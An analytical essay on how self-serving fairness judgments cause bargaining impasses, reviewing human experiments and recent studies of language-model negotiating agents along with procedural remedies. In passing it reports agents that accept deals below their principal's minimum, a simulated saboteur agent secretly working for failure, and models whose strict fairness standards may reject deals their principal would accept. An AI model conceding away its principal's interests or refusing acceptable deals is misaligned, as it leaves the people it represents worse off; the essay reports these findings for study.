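# Reducing impasses caused by self-serving fairness judgments, in people and in AI negotiators

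## How self-serving fairness judgments stop a deal

Self-serving fairness bias is the tendency to judge an outcome that favours one's own side as fair, or as the likely ruling. It occurs even when there is little to argue about. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) describe a questionnaire by the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis, who asked people what one person should earn for ten hours of work if another had earned $25 for seven hours of the same work. The average answer was $35.24 when respondents imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined that the other person had.

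Five dollars is a small difference, but in a negotiation both parties have the bias, and it pulls them in opposite directions. A deal that seems reasonable to one side then seems unfair to the other. This can lead to an impasse, in which the parties fail to agree even though some deal would have left both better off.

Lawsuits are the standard example of impasse. The longer a suit runs, the less money the two parties have between them, yet *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues, 1993) estimates that 5 percent of civil disputes fail to settle before trial. Economists usually attribute such failures to incomplete information (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*). On this account, neither bargainer knows how little the other would accept, and holding out is an expensive way to signal strength.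 The theory is hard to test because researchers rarely have a good measure of what bargainers don't know, and existing laboratory tests have given its specific models little support. Some legal scholars prefer a simpler explanation, in which both parties see that settling would save money but lose the savings while fighting over how to divide them (*Psychological Barriers to Litigation*). The experiments on self-serving bias removed private information about the dispute by having both sides read the same facts and know that they had.

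The problem now extends to language-model agents, which are language models that have a goal and a role and act over several turns. Here, they negotiate for a principal, the person or organisation they represent. Anyone who sets up a negotiation between such agents has reason to want remedies, which are changes to the negotiators' preparation or to the procedure that aim to reduce the bias or the impasses it causes. Psychologists and economists developed the known remedies for human negotiators. The experiments that established how the bias blocks a deal also used only human subjects, so any conclusions about agents drawn from them are inferences.

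### The accident case

Much of the evidence comes from an exercise based on the testimony in one real lawsuit. Loewenstein and his co-authors built it for their 1993 study, and Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used it again in *Creating Convergence*. One subject plays the plaintiff, a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision with a car, and another plays the defendant, the car's driver. Both read the same 27 pages of background facts, testimony and witness reports. A judge who read the same pages valued the claim at $30,560, but the subjects do not know this figure. If they fail to agree, the plaintiff receives that sum.

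Before they bargain, the subjects privately write down their best guess of the judge's award and the settlement they would consider fair. A good guess earns a reward. In a 1995 version, this was $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the true award, according to the economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). The reward is small, but it gives people a reason to write down an honest forecast rather than an opening bid. According to the same notes, the defendant starts with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1. The business students in the 1997 experiment played for points towards their grade in a negotiation class.

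Bargaining lasts up to six periods of five minutes each. At the end of each period, both sides submit a sealed bid. If the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If they do not, each side owes $5,000 in legal fees and the talks go on. If a pair settles for $40,000 after fifteen minutes, each side has paid $10,000 in fees over two rounds, so the plaintiff keeps $30,000. If a pair never settles, each side pays $25,000 in fees over five rounds, and the judge's award applies.

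After an impasse, the plaintiff collects $30,560 but has spent $25,000 to get there, leaving $5,560. The defendant loses $55,560. Any settlement between those two figures in the first five minutes would have made both better off. That range spans half the sum in dispute, yet some pairs still failed to settle within it.

The negotiators failed to reach a deal partly because they interpreted the same 27 pages of case materials differently. In the 1993 study, reviewed in *Experimental Law and Economics* (McAdams, 1998), plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than defendants did. The plaintiff's prediction minus the defendant's is called the expectation gap. The two sides differed even more on what settlement would be fair, by $17,709.

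Because roles were assigned at random, the average gap of $14,527 between the two sides' forecasts means that the role itself moved the forecast. The leading model of why cases reach trial, by the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein, also starts from mistaken forecasts, but it treats the mistakes as random. Some plaintiffs guess too high and others too low, and a trial follows when a plaintiff who guesses high happens to face a defendant who guesses low. Random mistakes alone would produce an average gap close to zero.

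The larger the gap, the less likely a pair was to settle. The 1993 study found this pattern, and so did the 1997 experiment, in which the average gap was $6,562 for the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 for the 10 that did not. These figures cover all the pairs, including those that received a remedy, and they show only a correlation. A stubborn person might both make inflated forecasts and turn down reasonable offers, in which case the forecasts would not be what prevented a settlement. To rule this out, the same researchers varied when people learned their role, in an experiment that *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* has since rerun in the laboratory.

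### When a deal is still possible

Two sides that disagree about what the judge will decide can still settle, because settling saves them both fees. Whether they do depends on whether those savings outweigh their disagreement.

Let P be the award the plaintiff expects and D the award the defendant expects. Let c(P) and c(D) be the fees that each can still avoid by settling now. A plaintiff who cares only about money will accept any settlement of at least P − c(P), because that is what she expects to have left after going to the judge. The defendant will pay anything up to D + c(D), for the same reason. The settlement zone is the range of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement, given what each expects. Here it runs from P − c(P) to D + c(D), and it contains at least one deal when

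P − D ≤ c(P) + c(D).

A deal is possible when the expectation gap is no larger than the two sides' combined avoidable costs. Fees they have already paid don't count, since no choice will bring them back. It also doesn't matter who is right. A plaintiff and a defendant can both be far off about what the judge will decide and still have the full zone to bargain in, as long as they are wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

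In the accident case, each side saves $5,000 for every period of fees it avoids, so settling with k periods still avoidable saves the pair $10,000 × k. The table applies this to two average gaps from the 1997 experiment, which tested asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case. The first gap, $21,783, is the average for the comparison group, who bargained without this help. The second is for all the pairs that failed to settle.

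| Bid | Periods of fees still avoidable (k) | Joint saving from settling | Width of the zone with a gap of $21,783 | Width of the zone with a gap of $41,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $50,000 | $28,217 | $8,200 |
| 2 | 4 | $40,000 | $18,217 | no zone |
| 3 | 3 | $30,000 | $8,217 | no zone |
| 4 | 2 | $20,000 | no zone | no zone |
| 5 | 1 | $10,000 | no zone | no zone |
| 6 | 0 | $0 | no zone | no zone |

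With a gap of $21,783, the zone closes only when k is 2 or less, from the fourth bid onwards. Delay wastes money and also weakens the incentive to settle, because the parties can no longer save the fees they have already paid. At the last bid there are no fees left to save, so any positive gap is enough to send the case to the judge.

Gaps varied widely around the $21,783 average. The standard error that Babcock and colleagues report for that figure implies a standard deviation of about $20,000 across pairs. If the gaps followed a bell curve, roughly one unaided pair in twelve had a gap above $50,000 and no settlement zone even at the first bid. Incompatible forecasts could therefore explain some very early refusals.

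The formula also assumes that people value an uncertain award at its expected value. Most people would accept a worse settlement to avoid the risk, which would widen the zone and make a failure to settle harder to explain by forecasts alone.

### Refusing an offer that seems unfair

A pair with the average gap has room for a deal at each of the first three bids, so mistaken forecasts alone would not explain why it turned down offers there. One possible reason is ordinary haggling, since either side may hope for a bigger share of the saving. The bias can also stop a deal when a negotiator understands that an offer beats going to court but rejects it anyway because it seems unfair. Loewenstein says in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they regard as unfair.

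Two results from the 1993 study support this. Disagreement about the fair settlement was a slightly better predictor of whether a pair would settle than disagreement about the judge's award. And varying legal costs across subjects had no significant effect on how often pairs settled, although the formula implies that higher costs should produce more settlements by widening the zone. McAdams relays the explanation that people judged fairness by the merits of the case alone, and legal fees have no bearing on who caused an accident. An earlier experiment by Linda Stanley and Don Coursey, which used tokens in place of a lawsuit, also failed to find that costlier trials raise the settlement rate. Together, the two null results make it hard to believe that negotiators only compare an offer with their forecast net of fees, though neither proves that costs are irrelevant.

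The cleaner evidence comes from disputes where the parties have no judge's ruling to predict. In Thompson and Loewenstein's first experiment, 42 business students bargained in pairs, one for the union and one for management, over the hourly wage at a small steel fabrication firm. Both read the same five-page description. They exchanged written offers and could not talk. After two days without a deal, a strike began. A strike of D days cost the union $50,000D + $5,000D² and management $100,000D + $15,000D², so each additional day cost both sides more than the last. After 20 days of strike, management's last offer became the wage.

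Before bargaining, each student wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. Their grades did not depend on the answer. On average, union negotiators put the fair wage at $10.61 and management negotiators put it at $10.46.

The disputed fifteen cents an hour was not much to strike over. Each dollar on the wage was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million, so fifteen cents was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days. By the cost formulas, seven days cost the union $595,000, about as much as it could have gained, and management $1,435,000, nearly twice what it could have saved. Pairs that disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes. In the fitted equation, each ten cents of disagreement went with about 1.4 extra days of strike, and the disagreement accounted for roughly a quarter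 of the variation in strike length between pairs.

The second experiment ruled out more alternative explanations. In it, 180 people represented either a teachers' union or a school board and bargained over a teachers' salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Everyone received a schedule of both sides' payoffs and strike costs and took a quiz to show that they understood it, so nobody had private information about money. Only four of the 90 pairs avoided a strike, and the average strike lasted 9.9 days, although the midpoint of $25,000 was obvious. Among people who gave their opinion before bargaining, the union's representatives thought a fair salary was about $355 higher than the board's representatives did.

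Thompson and Loewenstein found a correlation of 0.50 between the length of the strike and disagreement about fairness measured before bargaining. The correlation was only 0.07 when they measured the disagreement afterwards, by which time it had shrunk to $170. Long strikes are unlikely to have caused the initial disagreement, since it was measured before they began. But stubbornness could explain the correlation if stubborn negotiators both hold inflated views of what is fair and strike for longer. The strikes were also costly delays rather than full impasses, because the rules imposed a salary after 20 strike days.

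Half of the pairs also received a page of background describing larger classes and cuts to teaching assistants on one side, and better benefits and free day care on the other. A separate group of readers had judged the page neutral. Only 22 percent of the pairs who received it settled at the $25,000 midpoint, compared with 43 percent of the other pairs. The page raised the teachers' idea of a fair salary by about $150 but did not significantly change the board's. Thompson and Loewenstein concluded that more information can make a dispute worse. Their data support this only in part, because the page had no direct effect on how long the strikes lasted.

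Stanley and Coursey had found the reverse in their token experiment, where drawing a coloured chip from an urn took the place of a trial. Subjects who could sample more chips beforehand settled more often. The two findings are compatible if the effect of information depends on whether it is open to interpretation. Both sides interpret a count of coloured chips the same way, but negotiators can justify different salaries depending on whether they think free day care or crowded classrooms should count.

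Sometimes negotiators disagree about which standard of fairness to use. Thompson and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets. One player would receive $20 for winning, and the other $5. The $20 player argued for an equal split of the tickets. The $5 player wanted 80 of them, which would give both players an expected $4. Both rules are reasonable, and each player chose the one that was more profitable for them. Pairs disagreed more often when the $5 player knew both prizes and so could argue for equal expected winnings.

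### Wishes, or a need for the story to fit

There are two main explanations for why two people who read the same pages would reach different views, and they lead to different expectations about AI negotiators.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion that the reasoner wants to be true. The plaintiff wants $100,000 and also wants to feel that she deserves it, so she readily accepts evidence in her favour and scrutinises evidence against her. On this account, her wish causes the bias, so removing the wish or giving her a stronger opposing one should reduce it.

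In a coherence shift, people revalue evidence until it all fits one conclusion, and this can happen even when they have no wish for that conclusion. Because it is hard to keep seeing mixed evidence as mixed, a reader who leans slightly towards one side gives a little more credit to the facts that agree and a little less to the others. This strengthens the lean, which changes the value of the facts again, until the evidence seems consistent. Suppose that a witness in the accident case is unsure how fast the motorcycle was going. Someone reading as the plaintiff may take this to mean there is no proof of speeding, while someone reading as the defendant may take it to mean the motorcycle could well have been speeding. Their roles give them different initial leans, which grow stronger as they try to make sense of the evidence, so they finish with opposite conclusions.

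Both accounts can explain role-induced bias, the shift in judgment that comes from being on one side, even one assigned at random. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions, gives an example from moot court competitions. Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned law students to one side of an appeal, and the students then judged that the evidence strongly supported their side. Random assignment rules out prior sympathy as the cause, but it is unclear whether the students wanted their side to be right or had simply read everything from its point of view.

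Thompson and Loewenstein studied what negotiators remembered to find the mechanism behind the bias. After bargaining, those who had read the background page recalled an average of 4.18 facts in favour of their own side and 3.52 in favour of the other. Negotiators whose recall was more one-sided also had more one-sided views of a fair salary, though for the teachers this link was only marginally significant. However, when they rated the importance of the facts they had recalled, neither side favoured its own. This is some evidence against a coherence shift, which should affect such ratings. But as Thompson and Loewenstein noted, the ratings covered only recalled facts, and negotiators may not have recalled facts they had dismissed on first reading. They did not rule out motive either. Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed the later experiments and attributed the bias to selective evaluation of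 information, which fits wishful thinking and coherence-seeking equally well. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner later designed experiments to distinguish the two.

If motivated reasoning fully explains the bias, a negotiator with no wishes should not have it. Two such negotiators reading the same 27 pages would still make errors, but the errors would be random, as Priest and Klein assumed, and the gap between their expectations would average zero. If coherence shifts cause the bias, the gap should persist, because they require only a role and ambiguous evidence. Rewarding accuracy or appealing for honesty works against a wish, so neither should help a negotiator that has none. Changing when a negotiator learns its role, or which facts it has to weigh, could help whether or not the negotiator has wishes.

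Rejecting an offer because it seems unfair is different from misjudging the award. A negotiator that cares only about its principal's payoff has no reason to give up any of that payoff to refuse an unfair offer, and should settle whenever it sees a range of settlements that both sides would accept. It could still misjudge the award so badly that it sees no such range.

It is much less clear whether a language-model agent counts as a negotiator without wishes. Its instructions usually contain a goal, and "get the best deal for the plaintiff" may bias its reading of a file just as a wish would. Its training text also includes many advocates' arguments for their clients, and it may reproduce the advocates' forecasts along with their arguments. So an agent that predicts a high award when it represents the plaintiff has shown role-induced bias, but the forecast alone does not reveal the cause.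 It would be more informative to tell an agent which side it will represent and ask only for an accurate forecast, without instructing it to win. The bias should disappear with the goal if the motivated account is right, but if the coherence account is right, it should remain as long as the agent knows its side while it reads.

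## Finding out why language-model agents fail to agree

Two agents can fail to reach a deal for reasons unrelated to fairness, and a remedy for biased judgment won't help in those cases. The table lists five causes in the order it makes sense to check them, because the early ones are easy to rule out and can look like the later ones. For instance, if the software failed to record an agreement, there is no use asking what the agents thought was fair.

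| Cause | What the transcript shows | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No settlement zone under the principals' limits | Both agents go as far as their limits allow, and the limits do not meet | Nothing within the talks, though the principals can review how they set the limits |
| Protocol failure | Offers are still getting closer when the turns run out, or the agents agree in words that the software does not recognise | More turns, a fixed format for accepting, and a person who reads the failed runs |
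| An instruction to maximise | An agent turns down an offer that it admits is better than no deal, because it hopes for more | A different instruction |
| Different fairness principles, whichever side the agent is on | The agents accept the same facts but argue for different rules, such as equal shares or the greatest total value | Agreement on a principle or procedure before the talks, or a neutral assessor |
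| Role-induced bias | Each agent reads the same facts in favour of its own side | Reading the file before learning the role, listing the weaknesses of its own case, perhaps a warning about the bias, or a neutral assessor |

The last two causes can produce the same transcript, in which both agents call an offer unfair and give reasons that look sincere. Swapping the agents' sides and running the case again separates the two causes. An agent with a fixed principle will give the same verdict from the other side, while an agent with role-induced bias will change its verdict to suit its new role.

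### Talks with no possible deal, and deals that go unrecorded

If the plaintiff's principal will take no less than $50,000 and the defendant's will pay no more than $40,000, no agreement would leave both sides better off, so the agents should walk away, and their failure to agree is not an impasse. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, separates such cases from those in which a deal is possible, and records whether the talks ended in a rejection, a walk-away, a timeout or an agreement. It treats cases as hardest to recognise when the two limits almost meet and the other side's signals are weak or pushy. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) sorts outcomes in a similar way, counting a walk-away as correct if no deal was possible and as a failed search if one was. It has a separate class for false agreements, which agents reach when no acceptable deal exists.

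Only someone who knows both limits can make this check, so a researcher usually can, but two companies negotiating with each other cannot. The limits may also be biased before the agents receive them. If two principals had the average expectation gap of the pairs that failed to settle in the accident case, and turned their forecasts into limits, even unbiased agents could not settle after the first bid. In that case, the people who set the limits would need the remedy.

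Software can also fail to detect a deal that the agents made. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bargained in free text over how to divide some goods, and a program searched the text for an acceptance. It marked 3 of 30 runs as failures. The researchers read those three transcripts and found genuine agreements in two. In one of these, an agent had never used the word ACCEPT, and in the other, an agent had put it on the wrong line. In the third run, an agent had added the word to its own counter-proposal. Counting the two agreements lowers the failure rate from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

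The opposite error is to count a deal as a success because the agents said yes, even though it has no effect. *TradeWar* (2026), a simulation of trade talks between countries, describes conversations that end in agreement without producing a valid term on tariffs or shares.

When agents fail to agree in nearly every run, the cause is more likely to be the set-up than biased judgment, which should block only some deals. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) simulated negotiations with models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini and DeepSeek families. All 135 runs that used the models' built-in reasoning ended without agreement, as did 179 of the 180 runs without it. In a further condition, called the ledger, 141 of 180 runs reached a negotiated ending under the same protocol and with the same software reading the results. Agreement was therefore possible, but switching on reasoning did not help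 the agents reach it.

### Holding out on instruction

An agent told to get as much as it can may refuse a good offer without misjudging anything. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from talks among five agents representing parties such as a company, a ministry and a local community. The agents have at most 15 rounds to settle five issues, and a deal needs four of the five votes. Each agent has a private minimum below which it should prefer no deal. One of the five secretly wants the talks to fail.

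In the main version, two of the four honest agents are hard bargainers. They are instructed to hold out for more than their minimum and to concede only after evidence builds up that the others are unlikely to offer more. Every game contains a deal that meets the minimum of all four honest agents, and those four have enough votes to pass it. Yet agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in only 47.0 percent of games, and agents running Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5 percent. Hard bargainers running Gemini voted against 72.3 percent of the proposals that met their own minimum, and those running Grok voted against 80.9 percent. One agent turned down a deal in round 8 of 15 on the grounds that it was too early to settle without its top priority.

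These agents were following their instructions, so the instructions need to change. The other honest agents in the study had a milder instruction, which counts any deal as a success if it clears the minimum and protects the agent's main priorities. It is unclear how much the milder wording helps, because the version of the experiment with only one hard bargainer also used different games.

The talks also failed because the agents did not make full use of their trust in one another, a problem specific to groups. Sarker and colleagues call the resulting loss of agreement the trust-agreement gap. After each game, the agents in some conditions scored how much they trusted one another. By the fifth game, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 percent of assessments, but having the scores did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. Some honest agents expected the saboteur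 to vote no, concluded that the deal would fail anyway, and voted no themselves, which defeated a deal that could have passed.

Guidance on how to use the scores raised agreement among Grok agents by up to 23 percentage points over agents without scores. With random scores, the same guidance made no significant difference. In the main version, it did not significantly help Gemini agents even when the scores were accurate. A fairness remedy would not address this failure, because the agents had already correctly identified the deal as good enough but mispredicted the vote.

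Both models have newer successors, which may not have the same low agreement rates. With reasoning turned on and no trust scores, two newer models in the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed in about 95 percent of games.

Training can have the same effect as an instruction to maximise. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained buyer and seller agents together, rewarding each for its own bargaining payoff. The agents became aggressive, the results favoured the seller, and total welfare fell below what untrained agents had achieved. Since a price only moves money between buyer and seller, the lower total suggests that some worthwhile sales did not happen. Rewording the prompt may not undo behaviour learned in training.

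### Bargaining habits that look like principles

Models also bargain in ways that nobody instructed them to. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, all since superseded. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against itself as buyer and seller. The seller's cost varied between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. Many sellers opened at a price of 50 regardless of their cost. The opening price largely predicted the final one, with a correlation of about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

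In a single transcript, an agent that keeps returning to 50 may seem to believe that 50 is fair. Rerunning the game with different costs would show whether it has a reason for choosing that number. The experiment measured prices, not impasses, and a favourite price blocks a deal only if it lies outside the other side's limit. But Ríos and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which agents in consumer markets deadlocked even though their limits overlapped.

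Some models also adapt poorly to their circumstances. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given this task settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the limits. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini agents settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain. When the researchers varied each side's time pressure and alternatives to a deal, the GPT-4o-mini median stayed at $225,000 whether the seller was strong or weak.

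Background facts could matter more than bargaining power. With a strong seller, the median price between GPT-4.1-mini agents was $232,500 with a description of the house and its neighbourhood, and $225,000 without one. The description changed neither side's limit, but it moved the price three-quarters of the way across the settlement zone. The study also covered GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini. All four models are small and newer ones have replaced them, and the results again concern prices. Still, models in the study tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak. A weak party that concedes too little could lose a deal it badly needs, and changing its view of fairness would not prevent that.

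### Different rules of fairness

People in the lottery-ticket experiment picked whichever rule of fairness paid them more, but two models can disagree about the rule even when neither has anything to gain. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one test, each model chose which of five unequal divisions was fairest. GPT-4o chose the least unequal division in 89 percent of its answers. Gemini chose the most unequal one, which also had the highest total value, in 93 percent.

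If those two models represented the parties to a dispute, each could sincerely reject the other's idea of a fair deal. Neither swapping their sides nor delaying the assignment of roles would help, since the disagreement does not come from the roles. The parties would have to choose a rule in advance.

Naming the rule in the prompt may not be enough. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about equality, GPT-4o produced the equal division in only about 17 percent of answers, and the other three models did so less often. Yet GPT-4o and Claude usually picked the equal division when it appeared in a list of options. Models of that generation seem to have had trouble working out an equal division themselves. Giving agents a list of possible settlements might therefore work better than asking them to propose a fair one. All four models are now old, and newer ones may have less trouble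 with the arithmetic.

A more recent audit, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), found a problem that could arise even when both agents apply the same rule. It compared models with 150 people on the same questions. Each respondent played one of four pirates and received some of ten items of treasure. In some versions, respondents judged whether their share was acceptable. In others, they chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate.

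The models applied stricter rules than people did. In one comparison, people found their share acceptable 73 percent of the time, against 30 percent for GPT-5.6-Terra, 28 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Most models reliably approved of a division only if it was envy-free, meaning that the respondent preferred no other share to their own. People disagreed with one another about shares that met only a weaker standard, while the advanced reasoning models rejected nearly all of them.

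An envy-free division often does not exist when the goods cannot be split. If two parties want the same house and nothing is available to compensate the loser, the loser will envy the winner. Han and colleagues warn that a model with such a strict standard may reject deals that its principal would accept. Two copies of the same model would agree on the rule but might still find no deal that satisfies it.

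The audit involved no bargaining, so this is a prediction, and another of the audit's results is evidence against it. When a swap would benefit both pirates, the models accepted it more than 80 percent of the time and people less than half the time. The wording of the question also affected which rule the models used. The three models whose reasoning the researchers examined mostly considered their own payoff when asked about a swap, but when asked whether a share was acceptable, they mostly compared it with a proportional or envy-free share. An agent that has to judge whether an offer is "fair" may therefore refuse a deal that it would accept if the deal were presented as a trade.

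GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the audit, is no longer OpenAI's latest. Still, the advanced reasoning models were among the strictest, so the stricter standard is not limited to old or small models.

### Judgments that move with the assigned side

The audit cannot show role-induced bias, because every respondent judged their own share and none judged as an outsider. Hosseini and Khanna made that comparison by asking each model to divide four goods among three people, first as an outsider and then as one of the three. The results went in both directions.

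In one problem, GPT-4o most often gave the third person goods worth 43 points when it answered as an outsider and 52 when it played that person. In another problem, GPT-4o lowered the second person's payoff from 60 points to 20 when it played that person. Gemini 1.5 Pro raised its own payoff from 52 to 97 in one role and cut it from 93 to 48 in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its own payoff from 43 to 23 in one case. Llama 3's most common division was the same in nearly every role.

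If this pattern held in a negotiation, a remedy that assumes self-serving agents would sometimes push in the wrong direction. But the role may not have caused all of the shifts. Listing the three people in a different order made Claude's most common answer to one of these problems 73 percentage points less frequent. Writing "you" into a prompt changes the wording as well as the model's role, and models this sensitive to wording might have changed their answers even if the role had no effect.

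The task is also a poor test of the bias that blocks settlements. Herreiner and Puppe, who designed the original problems, found no significant difference between people who judged as outsiders and people who had a share at stake. Every good in these problems has a stated value, so there is nothing to interpret, unlike in the accident case. A mixed result on them is therefore weak evidence of how a model would interpret a disputed case file.

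Legal documents come closer to that situation. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) asked o1 and Llama 3.3 70B to summarise 200 opinions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each model wrote as a judge, as a lawyer for either side, and with no role. Other models checked which facts from the opinion each summary included. Summaries written in a lawyer's role left out more facts than those written as a judge or with no role.

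The omissions did not clearly favour the client. In criminal cases, defence summaries included facts that helped the defendant only 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points more often than facts that hurt him, depending on which model did the labelling. Summaries with no role leaned further towards the defence, by about 4.7 points. Three people with Swiss legal training saw a stronger effect in the ten cases they reviewed. They judged that all of o1's defence summaries favoured the defence, while fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries did.

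The prompts may explain much of this. They told defence lawyers and private lawyers to argue for their client and rebut the other side, but told prosecutors to consider the evidence in both directions. Following those instructions would produce partisan summaries for the defence and private lawyers and more balanced ones for the prosecutors, which is largely what the models wrote. That is closer to following an instruction to argue than to misjudging a case. Neither model had to predict a ruling, and both have since been superseded.

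The results still matter for anyone building an agent that works in stages. If the agent first summarises the file as an advocate and later forecasts the award from that summary, it cannot use any facts it left out. Cho and colleagues warn that small biases can grow in this way when each step relies on the one before. Having the agent forecast from the full file would be a simple precaution, though nobody seems to have tested it in negotiations.

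### Agents that agree too readily

Many pairs of agents already reach agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms in a supply chain, 98.9 percent of talks ended in a deal. The agents lost value mainly by being slow. They took 2.98 rounds on average and kept 66.2 percent of the possible gains after losses from delay, while ideally rational bargainers would have taken 1.25 rounds and kept 96.4 percent. A remedy for impasses could at most prevent the 1.1 percent of talks that failed, though it might shorten the others.

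A high rate of agreement can also hide bad deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o, a model since superseded, tended to make concessions and propose whatever the other side was likely to accept, while fairness constrained people more. In the talks that Sarker and colleagues studied, GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5 percent of games, but in 67.8 percent of those agreements a party accepted less than its own minimum, which left its principal worse off than with no deal.

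A remedy that works on people could harm an agent that already concedes too much. Listing the weaknesses of its own case might make an overconfident negotiator reasonable, but it might lead this agent to give away more. The rate of agreement would rise or stay the same, but the principal would get a worse deal. It is therefore worth checking that the agents can refuse an offer below their limit before adding any remedy.

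### No direct test of the remedies

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that tests any of the human remedies on pairs of language-model agents and measures whether more pairs reach a deal. A paper on another subject could include such a test, since researchers who build these agents know the human work. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) and *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) both cite Babcock and Loewenstein's review of bargaining impasse.

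The experiments on role effects used single models that divided goods or summarised opinions, and the experiments on bargaining did not ask both agents to forecast the same ruling. So we also do not know how much two agents' forecasts would differ after they read the same case file from opposite sides, or whether a larger gap would make them less likely to settle. Until someone measures both, the evidence for using any of these remedies on agents comes from experiments with people and tests of single models.

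## Agreeing on a procedure before stating positions

Two parties who cannot agree on a result may still agree on how to reach one. They can choose a division rule, a price formula, the evidence that will count, a tie-break or an arbitrator. If they do this before either knows which result the choice will favour, self-serving fairness bias has little influence on the choice, because neither party can tell which option would benefit it.

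The negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981), by Roger Fisher and William Ury, similarly urges negotiators to settle differences by objective criteria, such as market value, precedent or what a court would decide, instead of by pressure. The book does not measure whether following this advice prevents impasses.

Agreeing on a procedure closes the gap between two sides' judgments only if both sides get the same answer when they apply it. In the accident case, both sides had the same criterion from the start, the judge's award, but their forecasts of it differed because they had to interpret the evidence. A published price index gives both sides the same answer right away, while "what a court would decide" does so only after a court has decided, when the parties have already paid the fees they wanted to avoid.

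### What people accept from a fair procedure

In experiments with lotteries, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005, *Fair Procedures*) concluded that people judge the fairness of a procedure separately from the fairness of the allocation it produces, although the two judgments are linked.

The working-paper version, *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (2006), reports two results that bear on negotiation. The first comes from a battle of the sexes, a game in which both players gain by agreeing but each prefers a different agreement. One player made a proposal, and the other accepted or rejected it. Players accepted and rejected proposals in a similar pattern whether the first player could propose an unbiased allocation or an unbiased random draw. In the second game, a random draw selected the offer, and people accepted a lopsided offer more readily when the draw was unbiased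 than when it was biased.

According to the economists Sugden and Wang, it is widely recognised that people may find the same inequality more or less acceptable depending on how it came about. They also argue that research on the subject has covered too narrow a range of procedures.

This is encouraging for goods that nobody can split. If two parties want the same house, no division will satisfy both, but they might both accept a coin toss. The same approach could also help with the models that Han and colleagues audited, many of which approved only of envy-free shares. Whether those models would accept losing a fair draw is an open question.

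However, these experiments measured whether people accept an outcome, not whether they avoid an impasse. The players had no ambiguous evidence to argue about, and they didn't have to agree on a procedure because the researchers supplied it. Someone who would accept the result of a coin toss may still refuse to settle a dispute that way. For example, a plaintiff who is sure she deserves $100,000 has little reason to gamble for it at even odds.

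### Two partners with unequal stakes

Suppose that two companies send agents to set up a joint project. Company A will put in $60,000 and company B $20,000, and nobody knows how much the project will bring in. The agents consider three rules for dividing the proceeds, R:

- equal shares, which give A 0.5R
- shares in proportion to the stakes, which give A 0.75R
- repaying both stakes and splitting the remaining profit or loss equally, which gives A $60,000 + (R − $80,000)/2

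The table shows what each company would receive if the project did well or badly.

| Rule | Project brings in $120,000 | Project brings in $40,000 | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A $60,000, B $60,000 | A $20,000, B $20,000 | A $40,000, B $40,000 |
| Proportional shares | A $90,000, B $30,000 | A $30,000, B $10,000 | A $60,000, B $20,000 |
| Repay stakes, split the rest | A $80,000, B $40,000 | A $40,000, B $0 | A $60,000, B $20,000 |

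A's agent will reject equal shares at once. The stakes are already known, so it can see that A does worse under this rule whether the project succeeds or fails. Under either of the other two rules, each company's average return equals its stake. These rules differ only in risk, since repaying the stakes makes A's return steadier and B's less steady. Unless the companies care a lot about risk, their agents can pick either one.

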